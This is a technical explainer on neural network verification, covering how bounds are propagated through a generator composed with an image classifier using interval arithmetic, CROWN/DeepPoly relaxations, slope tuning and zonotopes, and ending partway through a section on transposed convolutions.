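# Bound propagation through composed generator and classifier networks

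## What does it mean to verify a classifier over the images a generator can produce?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which checks finitely many inputs, a proof also covers inputs in the set that nobody has collected. For image classifiers, researchers have mostly used the set of images that differ only slightly, pixel by pixel, from one photograph. A newer approach uses the set of images that a generative model can produce, where the model is a network that turns a few numbers into an image. The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one combined network and tries to prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can output.

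### Pixel distance and its limits

An image classifier f turns an image into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Given an image x̄ whose correct class is y, the usual robustness question is whether f picks y for every image x with ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel differs between x and x̄ by more than ε. An image in that set that f misclassifies is an adversarial example. The set is infinite, so cross-validation and other statistical checks cannot settle the question, as Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

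This "pixel ball" is a good model of faint noise, and it suits verifiers because it is just a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. It is a poor model of most other changes. If a white pen stroke on a black background shifts sideways by its own width, some pixels go from 0 to 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The distance between the two pictures is then 1, the maximum, though any reader sees the same digit. Raising ε to cover such shifts doesn't help, because a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Even at radius 0.5, the balls around any two images share a uniform grey picture, and a classifier cannot give that picture both images' labels if they differ.

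Robustness inside the ball is also weak evidence of robustness outside it. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist pixel noise. Its accuracy was 92.7% under a strong pixel attack, but 0.6% when the attacker could instead choose the worst of 300 combinations of rotation and shift.

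Rotation and shear have formulas that, given the angle, show where each pixel's value comes from. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) builds a verifier on such formulas, and describes the problem as intrinsically much harder than the pixel ball because pixel values vary so nonlinearly with the angle. Fog is harder to describe. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a standard collection of image changes, a procedural algorithm draws a unique cloud of fog for each image, so no short list of parameters covers them all. Real fog also thickens with distance, which a photograph doesn't record. A change of viewpoint can reveal an ear or a wheel that the first picture did not contain.

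### Two kinds of generator

If nobody can write the set down, one can try to learn it. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of images, each an original and a changed version of it, to make such changes. The generator takes an original image and a latent vector, which is a short list of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. Different latent vectors produce different versions of the same original.

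Their generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder (conditional VAE). Training involves three networks:

- The encoder takes both the original x and the changed image x̃, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over latent vectors.
- The decoder takes x and a latent vector drawn from that distribution, and tries to rebuild x̃.
- The prior network takes x alone and outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each latent coordinate.

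Training maximises E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)). The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds x̃ well. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prior network's distribution p. This divergence should be small because, after training, new foggy versions of x are made without the encoder, by drawing a latent vector from p and decoding it.

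A conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random latent vector and a condition, such as a class label, into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) use an aircraft's sideways position on the runway and its heading error as the condition. Their generator outputs a small image of what a camera on the wing would record at that position and heading.

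### The learned perturbation set and the composed network

With a trained conditional VAE, the set of acceptable variations of an image x becomes a formula after all. In the notation of Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

Here G is the decoder, and the product z·σ(x) is elementwise. The vector z is the number of standard deviations to move from the prior mean in each coordinate, and δ limits the move. At z = 0 the decoder outputs its central version of the changed image. The definition does not guarantee that this version equals x, or even that S(x) contains x. A proof for a very small δ therefore covers only images close to one typical foggy version, which is a weaker result than a proof for any amount of fog.

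The property to prove is that f picks y for every image in S(x̄). This form is awkward for a verifier because its inputs must be described by simple constraints, and S(x̄) is a curved surface in a pixel space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, illustrate this problem with a head that turns from one side to the other. Any convex region of pixel space that contains both end pictures also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a nonsensical blend of two faces.

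The way out is to move the question back to z. Define the composed network

Q(z) = f(G(x̄, μ(x̄) + z·σ(x̄))),

which takes a latent vector and returns class scores. For each rival class j, define the margin Mⱼ(z) = Q_y(z) − Qⱼ(z), the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The classifier is right on the decoded image exactly when every margin is positive (a tie counts as an error). Now, every image in S(x̄) comes from at least one z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, and every such z decodes to an image in S(x̄). So "f picks y on all of S(x̄)" and "every margin is positive for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ" are the same statement. This step involves no approximation.

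It also makes the input much smaller. Because x̄ is fixed, μ(x̄), σ(x̄) and whatever the image itself contributes to the decoder's first layer are constants, which can be folded into that layer's weights and biases. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, Wu and colleagues use eight latent coordinates. The composed network then has eight inputs, a hidden layer of 200 or 400 neurons, and 784 neurons that hold the generated image, followed by the classifier's layers. The verifier searches an eight-dimensional region instead of a 784-dimensional one, but the composed network is deeper than the classifier alone and has an image-sized layer in the middle.

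The construction is the same for a conditional GAN, but without the scaling by μ and σ. The condition can also vary. Katz and colleagues let position and heading range over small intervals alongside two latent coordinates, so four inputs replace 128 pixels.

### Boxes, balls and the meaning of δ

The definition of S(x) does not specify which norm measures z. Wong and Kolter use the Euclidean norm, so their latent region is a ball. Most bound computations start from a latent box, in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, say −δ ≤ zᵢ ≤ δ. The procedure of Wu and colleagues accepts only linear formulas as conditions on the input, so it can handle a box but not a Euclidean ball.

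A box of half-width δ contains the ball of radius δ, so a proof over the box also covers the ball. The converse fails because the corners of the box lie at distance δ√k from the centre, where k is the number of latent coordinates. For k = 8, that distance is about 2.8δ, and the ball fills 1.6% of the box's volume. A counterexample found in a corner may therefore combine extreme values in a way that the ball excludes.

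The number δ counts standard deviations, so it doesn't measure visible change either. The standard deviation σ(x) differs between images and between trained models. If σ is 0.5 in some coordinate for one photograph and 2 for another, the same δ = 0.1 moves that coordinate of the decoder's input by at most 0.05 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and the decoder may then stretch those moves by different amounts. Wu and colleagues note that different images and different generators therefore have different relative certifiable radii.

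A value of δ means little unless we know what share of real changes it covers, because the scale varies between models. In Wong and Kolter's model of common image corruptions, radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 mark the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent encodings of real corrupted images. For their lighting model, they use radii from 7.35 to 17.

### The proof reaches only as far as the generator

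A proof about the composed network covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce dense fog, the proof does not cover images of dense fog, however large δ is.

Wong and Kolter measure how much a generator misses by taking real changed images from a test set and searching the latent region for the vector whose decoding comes closest to each one. The remaining distance is the approximation error, which averaged 0.005 for image corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. They also prove that a conditional VAE trained to a good enough value of its objective must have a small error of this kind, though they concede that the theoretical limit may be unattainable in practice. A pixel ball large enough to include the changed image has no such error, because it contains every nearby image, including implausible ones. Their search uses the whole latent region,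 so a certificate for a smaller δ covers fewer of the real changes than the approximation error suggests.

Generators can also err in the other direction, by producing images that no camera would take. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018), an early attempt to verify networks with latent variables, warns that extreme latent values can yield garbage, which is a good reason to limit the latent region. When verification fails, Wu and colleagues recommend looking at the decoded counterexample. It may be a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, or a bad image that shows where the generator needs more training data. A person has to decide which it is, because the formal specification doesn't distinguish between the two.

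### Where the idea came from

Several groups developed this construction within about three years, starting from different problems. Mirman and colleagues joined a decoder to a classifier of facial attributes and verified it along the line of latent vectors between a face and its mirror image. In the same year Wong and Kolter introduced learned perturbation sets, but certified their classifiers by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly perturbed copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Katz and colleagues put a GAN in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Xie and colleagues generalised the principle by allowing neural networks anywhere in a specification. Their example is the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign comes into view, which is hopeless to express in pixels but easy to state once a second network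 detects stop signs. Wu and colleagues then used Wong and Kolter's sets as specifications and sought deterministic proofs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends this work to driving controllers, using regions of a learned latent space.

### What a verifier can answer

Composing the generator and classifier into one network puts the verifier's task in the standard form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines a task as a network, a property and a time limit. The competition's format specifies the property by describing a counterexample to it. For a composed network, a counterexample would be a z in the latent box for which some rival class scores at least as high as y. If no such z exists, the property holds.

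A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Methods that encode the network exactly can be both, but *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that they cannot handle large networks. Faster methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. They compute the smallest margin over that larger set. If it is positive, the true margins are positive too, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses this test to certify a network. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because that margin may come from an output the network can't produce.

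For example, let z be a single latent number between −1 and 1, let r = max(0, z) be the output of one ReLU (the most common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero), and let the margin be r − z + 0.5. The true margin is always at least 0.5. If the over-approximation keeps only the range of r, from 0 to 1, and drops its link to z, it allows z = 1 with r = 0, where the margin is −0.5. This counterexample is spurious because the real ReLU gives r = 1 at z = 1.

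Branch and bound deals with such failures by splitting the problem and bounding each part. For z ≤ 0, r is 0 and the margin is 0.5 − z, which is at least 0.5. For z ≥ 0, r equals z and the margin is exactly 0.5. The property holds on both parts, so it holds on the whole range. A network with thousands of ReLUs can require a very large number of parts, but the splitting can stop once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, because each ReLU is then linear. But a sigmoid, the usual last layer of an image generator, stays curved no matter how finely we split its input range.

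A property proved by a verifier may not hold for the network as executed, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks in rounded floating-point numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used one fixed software version to check counterexamples, but they accept that the verdict may still depend on the numerical details of execution in cases extremely close to the decision boundary.

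## How are bounds carried from the latent box to the classifier's scores?

Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin over the entire latent box, using a fixed sequence of matrix operations and no search. Its simplest form carries a range for each neuron forward through the layers, and a tighter form carries a linear function backward from the margin to z. Both are sound, but they differ in how well they account for all the pixels coming from the same z.

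A toy network with one latent number shows the difference. Let z lie between −1 and 1. The generator computes h = max(0, z + 0.5) and outputs an image of two pixels, x₁ = h and x₂ = 0.5h + 0.25. The classifier's margin is m = x₁ − x₂ + 0.3. Substituting the pixels gives m = 0.5h + 0.05. Since h is never negative, the true minimum is 0.05, which occurs for every z from −1 to −0.5. This minimum is slightly above zero, so the classifier is right on every image.

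### Intervals, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation gives every neuron its own lower and upper limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by its centre c and its half-widths r. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector d, turns them into

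c′ = Wc + d and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. The absolute value is there because a negative weight flips a range but does not narrow it. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so the verifier simply applies them to both limits. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the toy network, z + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h lies between 0 and 1.5. The pixel x₁ has the same range as h, and x₂ lies between 0.25 and 1. The lower bound on the margin combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the margin is always positive.

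Every range up to and including the pixels was exact. The bound became loose at the subtraction, which paired x₁ = 0 (possible only when h = 0) with x₂ = 1 (possible only when h = 1.5). The formula for r′ gives the general case. After two consecutive affine layers with weights W₁ and then W₂, the true half-width is |W₂W₁| r, but interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁| r, in which weights of opposite sign no longer cancel. Here h has half-width 0.75 and enters the margin with weight 1 through x₁ and −0.5 through x₂. The true half-width of the margin is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while interval propagation gives 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, three times as much.

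This network has a simple fix. Gowal and colleagues merge the classifier's last linear layer with the step that subtracts one score from another before they compute the bound. If we also merge the layer that produces the pixels, the margin becomes 0.5h + 0.05, and even intervals give the exact answer, 0.05. But only neighbouring affine layers can be merged this way. A real image generator usually has a sigmoid or tanh between its last weights and the classifier's first ones, and the classifier has its own activations.

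Intervals can work well on networks trained for them. Gowal and colleagues included the interval bound in their classifiers' training loss, and training made the bound tight. The usual training of a VAE or a GAN does nothing to tighten the interval bound on the decoder.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Two well-known versions are CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). Both use the same basic construction for ReLU networks.

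Take a ReLU with input a and output h = max(0, a), and suppose we already know that a lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output always equals a. Neither case needs any approximation. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, bends somewhere inside the range, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

- The upper line is h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). It joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph, and since the graph of a ReLU bends upward, it never rises above this line.
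- The lower line is h ≥ αa, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. For positive a the line stays at or below a, and for negative a it stays at or below 0, so it never rises above the ReLU.

In the toy network, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The upper line is h ≤ 0.75a + 0.375, and the lower line is h ≥ αa.

The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, which has two lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. Singh and colleagues keep only one of them, because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers. They therefore have to choose which line to keep at each unstable neuron, and the choice matters a good deal.

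Some image decoders use a parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) show that the same construction works when the learned slope is at most 1. The upper line again joins the two end points of the graph, and the lower line may have any slope between the learned one and 1. The lines for sigmoid and tanh need more careful placement, but everything that follows applies to them too.

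### From the margin back to z

Once it has the lines, the verifier works backward through the composed network. At each layer, it keeps a row of coefficients A and a constant b such that the margin is at least A·v + b, where v is the vector of that layer's neuron values.

1. It begins with the difference between the correct class's output weights and the rival's. This gives the margin exactly, as a linear function of the classifier's last hidden layer.
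2. To cross a layer of ReLUs, it looks at the sign of each coefficient. Where the coefficient is positive, a smaller h means a smaller margin, so it replaces h by its lower line. Where the coefficient is negative, it replaces h by its upper line. Neither replacement can raise the result above the true margin.
3. To cross an affine layer with weights W and constant d, it replaces A by AW and adds A·d to b. This step is exact. Convolutions and transposed convolutions are affine as well, so it covers them.
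4. It repeats the last two steps through the rest of the classifier, across the pixels and through the generator, until only z is left.

The outcome is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the latent box: m ≥ A·z + b. Its minimum over a box with centre c and half-widths r needs no optimiser. Each latent coordinate moves to whichever end of its range lowers the sum, and the result is

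A·c − |A|·r + b.

Zhang and colleagues give similar formulas for other regions. For a Euclidean ball of radius δ, the subtracted term is δ times the Euclidean length of A. This formula applies to the ball in Wong and Kolter's definition of a learned perturbation set, so the ball does not have to be enlarged to a box first.

Now for the toy network. The first steps replace the pixels by their formulas in h, and the margin becomes 0.5h + 0.05 with no loss at all. The coefficient of h is positive, so the verifier needs the lower line. With slope 1 that line is h ≥ z + 0.5, which gives

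m ≥ 0.5(z + 0.5) + 0.05 = 0.5z + 0.3.

Here A = 0.5, c = 0, r = 1 and b = 0.3, so the minimum is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. This is much better than −0.7, but it is still not a proof. The minimum falls at z = −1, where the lower line allows h = −0.5, a value that no ReLU can output.

With slope 0, the lower line is h ≥ 0. This gives m ≥ 0.05, a bound that does not depend on the latent vector. The bound proves the property and equals the exact minimum of m.

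Linear relaxation can tighten bounds even across activations, where affine layers can't be merged. A small network from Singh and colleagues shows this. It has two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives p + q, another receives p − q, and the next neuron adds their outputs. Interval arithmetic bounds each output by 2 and the sum by 4. The relaxation's upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5(p + q) + 1 and 0.5(p − q) + 1. When they are added, q cancels, leaving p + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so the relaxation preserves only part of the dependence between the ReLU outputs.

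The procedure so far assumes that l and u are known. For the first layer of the generator, the interval formula gives them exactly. For any later neuron, the verifier treats that neuron as the output and runs the same backward substitution from it to z, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. It has to go through the layers in order, because the lines at each layer depend on limits that depend on the lines at all earlier layers.

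### Choosing the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly both give the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. That area is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule raised certified radii by up to 26% over an earlier method that always drew the lower line parallel to the upper one.

In the toy network, the area is 1.5 for slope 0 and 0.5 for slope 1. The rule therefore picks slope 1, which gives a bound of −0.2 and fails to prove the property, even though slope 0 proves it. The area depends only on the individual neuron, not on where in the latent box the margin is smallest. Here the margin is smallest where the ReLU is off, and slope 0 is exact there.

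Always using slope 0 would be no better. In the earlier example with r = max(0, z) and margin r − z + 0.5, slope 0 gives the same bound of −0.5 that failed before, while slope 1 gives the exact minimum. The two areas are equal in this case, and the published rules break the tie differently, with CROWN picking slope 1 and DeepPoly picking slope 0.

Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the best one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, called α-CROWN, as part of a complete verifier. It treats the slopes of all unstable ReLUs as adjustable parameters and uses gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound. After each step, it moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The search need not reach the optimum, because the bound is sound wherever it stops.

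For the toy network the bound is 0.05 − 0.25α, where α is the slope, and its gradient is −0.25. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 1, the slope falls to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the bound rises from −0.2 to −0.1375, −0.075, −0.0125 and 0.05. Any slope below 0.2 would have been enough for the proof.

The obvious alternative is linear programming. A linear program can use the whole triangle around each ReLU, including both lower lines, and find the exact minimum of the margin under those constraints. If l and u stay fixed, even the best slopes can only match that minimum. But Xu and colleagues point out that the limits of later neurons depend on the slopes at earlier ones, so tuning the slopes can tighten those limits and shrink the triangles. A linear program built on the old limits can't do that. In their illustration, the tuned bound soon became tighter than the linear program's.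 A new linear program built on the improved limits was only slightly tighter than the tuned bound, and solving one takes ten to a hundred times as long.

Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, a descendant of this method, as the winner of the 2026 competition. It tunes intermediate and final bounds together and adds branch and bound. But tuning doesn't always help. On an image decoder, Le and colleagues found that DeepPoly and α-CROWN proved the same 211 cases, and in every one the first pass had already met the required threshold.

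### Zonotopes

Zonotopes also keep track of shared dependence while moving forward. A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that several neurons can share. Singh, Gehr and colleagues built the verifier DeepZ on this idea in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Affine layers only combine the weights, so they lose no precision. DeepZ bounds an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds one new noise symbol for the position between them.

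In the toy network, z is the first noise symbol, e₁. The ReLU gives h = 0.5625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.1875e₂, where e₂ is a new symbol. Both pixels contain both symbols, so when the margin subtracts one pixel from the other, half of each noise term cancels, which leaves m = 0.33125 + 0.375e₁ + 0.09375e₂. The minimum is −0.1375. Backward substitution with a lower slope of 0.75 gives the same value because that slope makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The zonotope keeps the link between the pixels, and the proof fails only because the slope is fixed.

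### Joint bounds and two-stage bounds

The generator and classifier can be handled separately. The first stage computes a range for every pixel over the latent box, and the second runs a classifier verifier on the resulting box of images. This method is sound because the pixel box contains every image the generator can produce from the latent box. It needs no new software if a good classifier verifier is already available.

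In the toy network, the pixel box has x₁ from 0 to 1.5 and x₂ from 0.25 to 1. The images the generator can produce form a line segment inside it, from (0, 0.25) to (1.5, 1). The margin's true minimum over the box is −0.7, at the image (0, 1). A complete verifier run on the whole box would correctly report that image as a counterexample, but the generator cannot produce it, because x₂ is always 0.25 when x₁ = 0. Improving the second stage cannot fix this, because the first stage has already discarded the relation between x₁ and x₂ that rules the image out.

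The loss gets worse with real images. If a latent coordinate brightens a whole photograph, the pixel box around its outputs also contains every mix of brightened and unbrightened pixels, and the classifier must label all of those correctly too.

Joining the networks does not help by itself. Interval bound propagation on the composed network computes the same pixel box as the two-stage method, keeps no other information about z, and returns the same −0.7. The bounds improve only when the method tracks how the pixels depend jointly on z, as backward substitution and zonotopes do. Working in two stages is harmless if the first stage passes on something better than a box, such as a zonotope of images with its noise symbols. The classifier's verifier would then have the same information as in the joint computation.

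The limits inside the classifier also have to be computed from z. Suppose the classifier passed m through one more ReLU. Limits computed from the pixel box would run from −0.7 to 1.55, so the ReLU would count as unstable. Substituting back to z, with slope 0, gives limits of 0.05 and 0.8, so the ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. A verifier that substituted back to z only for the final margin, and took its hidden limits from the pixel box, would bring back much of the looseness that the substitution is meant to avoid.

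Le and colleagues measured how much it helps to encode the dependence between a network's inputs, using a decoder that reconstructs images sent by radio. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the transmitted values by the same unknown angle. One encoding gave each coordinate of the decoder's input a separate interval. The other used two numbers to describe a single rotation, which a linear layer in front of the decoder applied to all the values. They tested 350 combinations of image, noise level and permitted reconstruction error, with an angle of up to 10 degrees. They certified 19 combinations with separate intervals and 192 with the shared rotation. Interval bound propagation certified none with either encoding.

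These numbers come from a decoder trained to limit how strongly it amplifies changes in its input. With ordinary training, neither encoding certified anything. The experiment also varied how the decoder's input was described, not how pixels were passed to a classifier. It is good evidence that discarding a shared cause makes bounds much looser, but it doesn't measure how much joining a particular generator and classifier would tighten them.

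### The cost of going backward

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, carrying one margin back through a layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix. This takes about n² multiplications per layer, or mn² for the whole network, which is roughly as many as running the network once.

Bounding the hidden neurons takes far more computation. A full layer has n neurons, so the verifier carries n rows back together, and each layer they cross takes about n³ multiplications. For a network of m layers, Zhang and colleagues give a computational complexity of O(mn³) for the last layer's bounds and O(m²n³) when every earlier layer also gets its own backward pass. Their implementation took about a minute on one processor core to bound a classifier of more than 10,000 neurons. Slope tuning repeats the work at every gradient step, although graphics processors handle such matrix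 arithmetic well. On one graphics processor, Le and colleagues needed about a tenth of a second per DeepPoly query for a model with 143,400 parameters.

Running time grows with the square of the depth, so bounding the composed network takes longer than bounding the two networks one after the other. If the generator and classifier have the same depth and width, the composed network is twice as deep and takes about four times as long as either alone, while the two-stage method takes twice as long. The extra time is spent carrying the classifier's hidden neurons back through the generator as well. Layers in real image generators differ in width, and the pixel layer is often among the widest. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each value that enters a sigmoid needs its own pair of limits.

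## Why do bounds become loose in deep decoders with transposed convolutions?

An image decoder gets wider as the computation proceeds. *Verifying Design through Generative Visualization of Neural Activities* (2021) describes a typical GAN generator, which combines 64 random numbers with features of a brain recording to produce a 64 × 64 colour image. Its five transposed convolutions output 512 feature maps of size 4 × 4, 256 of 8 × 8, 128 of 16 × 16, 64 of 32 × 32 and finally three colour channels. The number of values doubles with each layer until it rises from 8,192 to 65,536, then falls to 12,288 in the image. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small fixed slope, follows each of the first four layers, so up to 122,880 neurons can be unstable. The last layer ends in a tanh, which needs its own relaxation.

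Bounds become loose in these decoders because the verifier discards correlations and adds errors at unstable ReLUs, and because the set of images is curved. The transposed convolutions themselves add no looseness under linear relaxation, since they are linear.

### Thousands of pixels that move together

Suppose one latent variable z ranges from −1 to 1 and changes pixel value i by gᵢz. If a classifier neuron sums the pixel values with weights wᵢ, its true half-width is |Σ wᵢgᵢ|, while interval bound propagation gives Σ |wᵢgᵢ|. When the products wᵢgᵢ have equal size but random signs, most of them cancel in the true sum. The true half-width then grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values, while the interval half-width grows in proportion to that number. The interval half-width is about 70 times the average true half-width for the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image,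 and about 140 times for a 64 × 64 image. Trained weights aren't random, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

Linear relaxation avoids this loss because it lets such terms cancel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by developers of that verifier, gives this as the reason backward substitution is much tighter than intervals.

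But the relaxation preserves only the linear part of the dependence. It allows the output of an unstable ReLU to lie anywhere between the lower and upper lines, and the verifier picks the worst position for each neuron separately. In the real network, z determines all the outputs together. A bound over thousands of unstable neurons may therefore be based on a combination of outputs that no latent vector can produce.

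### Errors that grow with depth

For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line passes above the bend at a height of −lu/(u − l). For a given width, this gap is largest when the range is symmetric, when it equals a quarter of the width. Backward substitution multiplies the error at each neuron by the size of that neuron's coefficient in the margin, so large weights in later layers magnify earlier errors. Errors also widen the computed ranges of later neurons, which makes more of those neurons count as unstable and gives each of them a larger gap.

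A network that merely copies a number shows how fast this can go. Let p lie between −1 and 1, and let every layer compute max(0, p) − max(0, −p), which is just p again. The true range is −1 to 1 at any depth. The computed range depends on the slope of the lower lines:

- With slope 1, which CROWN picks for a symmetric range, the computed range doubles at every layer. After five layers it runs from −32 to 32.
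- With slope ½, which makes the two lines parallel as in a zonotope, it grows by half at every layer and reaches about ±7.6 after five.
- With slope 0, which DeepPoly picks for a symmetric range, it stays at exactly ±1.

Depth alone therefore does not determine how loose a bound will be. A poor choice of slope loosens the bound more in a deep network because it affects every later layer, so tuning the slopes also helps more there. In this example, tuning would remove the whole error.

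### Averages of real images

Some looseness remains whatever the slopes are. Linear relaxations and zonotopes describe only convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any such set that encloses the generated images must therefore contain their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them. The hull includes the average of any two generated images, even when the generator never outputs that average.

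Consider a generator with one latent number z between −1 and 1 and two pixels, x₁ = max(0, −z) and x₂ = max(0, z). As z rises, the left pixel fades out and then the right one lights up. They are never lit together. Let the classifier's margin be

m = 0.3 − min(x₁, x₂),

which a small ReLU network can compute, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). One of the pixels is always dark, so the margin is 0.3 for every z, and the property holds comfortably.

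The generator outputs (1, 0) at z = −1 and (0, 1) at z = 1. Any convex set that contains both images must also contain their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.2. Keeping track of z doesn't rule this image out, because a convex set that contains the triples (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first number is z, must also contain (0, 0.5, 0.5). The generator actually outputs two dark pixels at z = 0.

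Backward substitution gives m ≥ −0.2 + (0.5 − β)z, where β is the lower slope of the classifier's ReLU. The best choice, β = 0.5, gives a bound of −0.2, which is the margin of the grey image. A linear program with the full triangle around every ReLU can't do better, because the grey image also satisfies all its constraints. Splitting the latent range at z = 0 tightens the bound, because the images on each side form a line segment, which is already convex.

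Taking the convex hull of the generated images does not loosen the bound if the classifier is linear, because a linear margin always reaches its minimum over the hull at one of those images. Real classifiers have nonlinear activations and may respond to an average of two images quite differently from how they respond to either one, so including the averages can loosen the bound.

### Convex methods on faces and digits

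In 2020, Mirman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. Their main decoder has 74,128 neurons and was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". Its output goes to an attribute detector with 24,676 neurons. The decoder has only three layers of ReLUs and two transposed convolutions, so it isn't deep. It also has no sigmoid or tanh at the end, so S-shaped activations cannot explain the result.

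They took 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, encoded each photograph as a latent vector, and joined the two vectors by a straight line segment. The task was to bound the fraction of the segment on which the detector's verdict stays the same. A fast hybrid zonotope method called HZono finished first but proved nothing. Two more precise methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, needed too much graphics memory for the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues compared them on networks for handwritten digits. They proved nothing there either. (The paper's main text gives the digit decoder 74,128 neurons as well, but its list of layers adds up to 14,512.)

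Their own method, ApproxLine, gives up convexity. It starts with the latent segment and follows it through the network:

1. At each ReLU layer, it cuts the segment wherever some neuron's input crosses zero. The layer is linear on each piece, so mapping the two end points gives the exact image of the piece.
2. When there are too many pieces, it replaces runs of short neighbouring ones by a box and carries the box forward with interval arithmetic. Longer pieces stay exact.
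3. At the output, it adds up the share of the original segment that lies in pieces and boxes with the desired verdict.

On the faces, ApproxLine bounded the fraction to within 0.002 on average, in under 30 seconds. The exact version, which never used boxes, often ran out of memory on the same task. On the digits it succeeded, but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators produce more pieces, and suggest that the number of pieces measures a model's "generative resolution". Improving the generator may therefore make its images harder to enclose.

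In a separate test with the turning head, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same throughout the turn, even for the worst of four autoencoders. The others changed at some point during the turn, so loose bounds did not cause the failures.

This is good evidence that a single convex enclosure can be useless on a generator, but the setting was unfavourable to convex methods. A segment between two photographs is a long path through latent space, and the corresponding path of images may curve a great deal. A small latent box around one image may cross far fewer ReLU boundaries. The comparison also left out backward substitution with tuned slopes and did not let the convex methods divide the segment into shorter ones. ApproxLine also does not carry over directly to boxes. A segment is easy to cut because the input to each first-layer ReLU crosses zero at most once along it. In an eight-dimensional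 box, the cuts are surfaces that intersect, so the number of pieces can grow much faster.

### A transposed convolution as a matrix

An ordinary convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each stop. A transposed convolution instead places a copy of the kernel in the output for every input value, multiplied by that value, and adds the copies where they overlap. With stride s, neighbouring copies start s positions apart. In one dimension the formula is

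y[n] = Σₘ x[m] · w[n − sm],

where x is the input, w the kernel and y the output.

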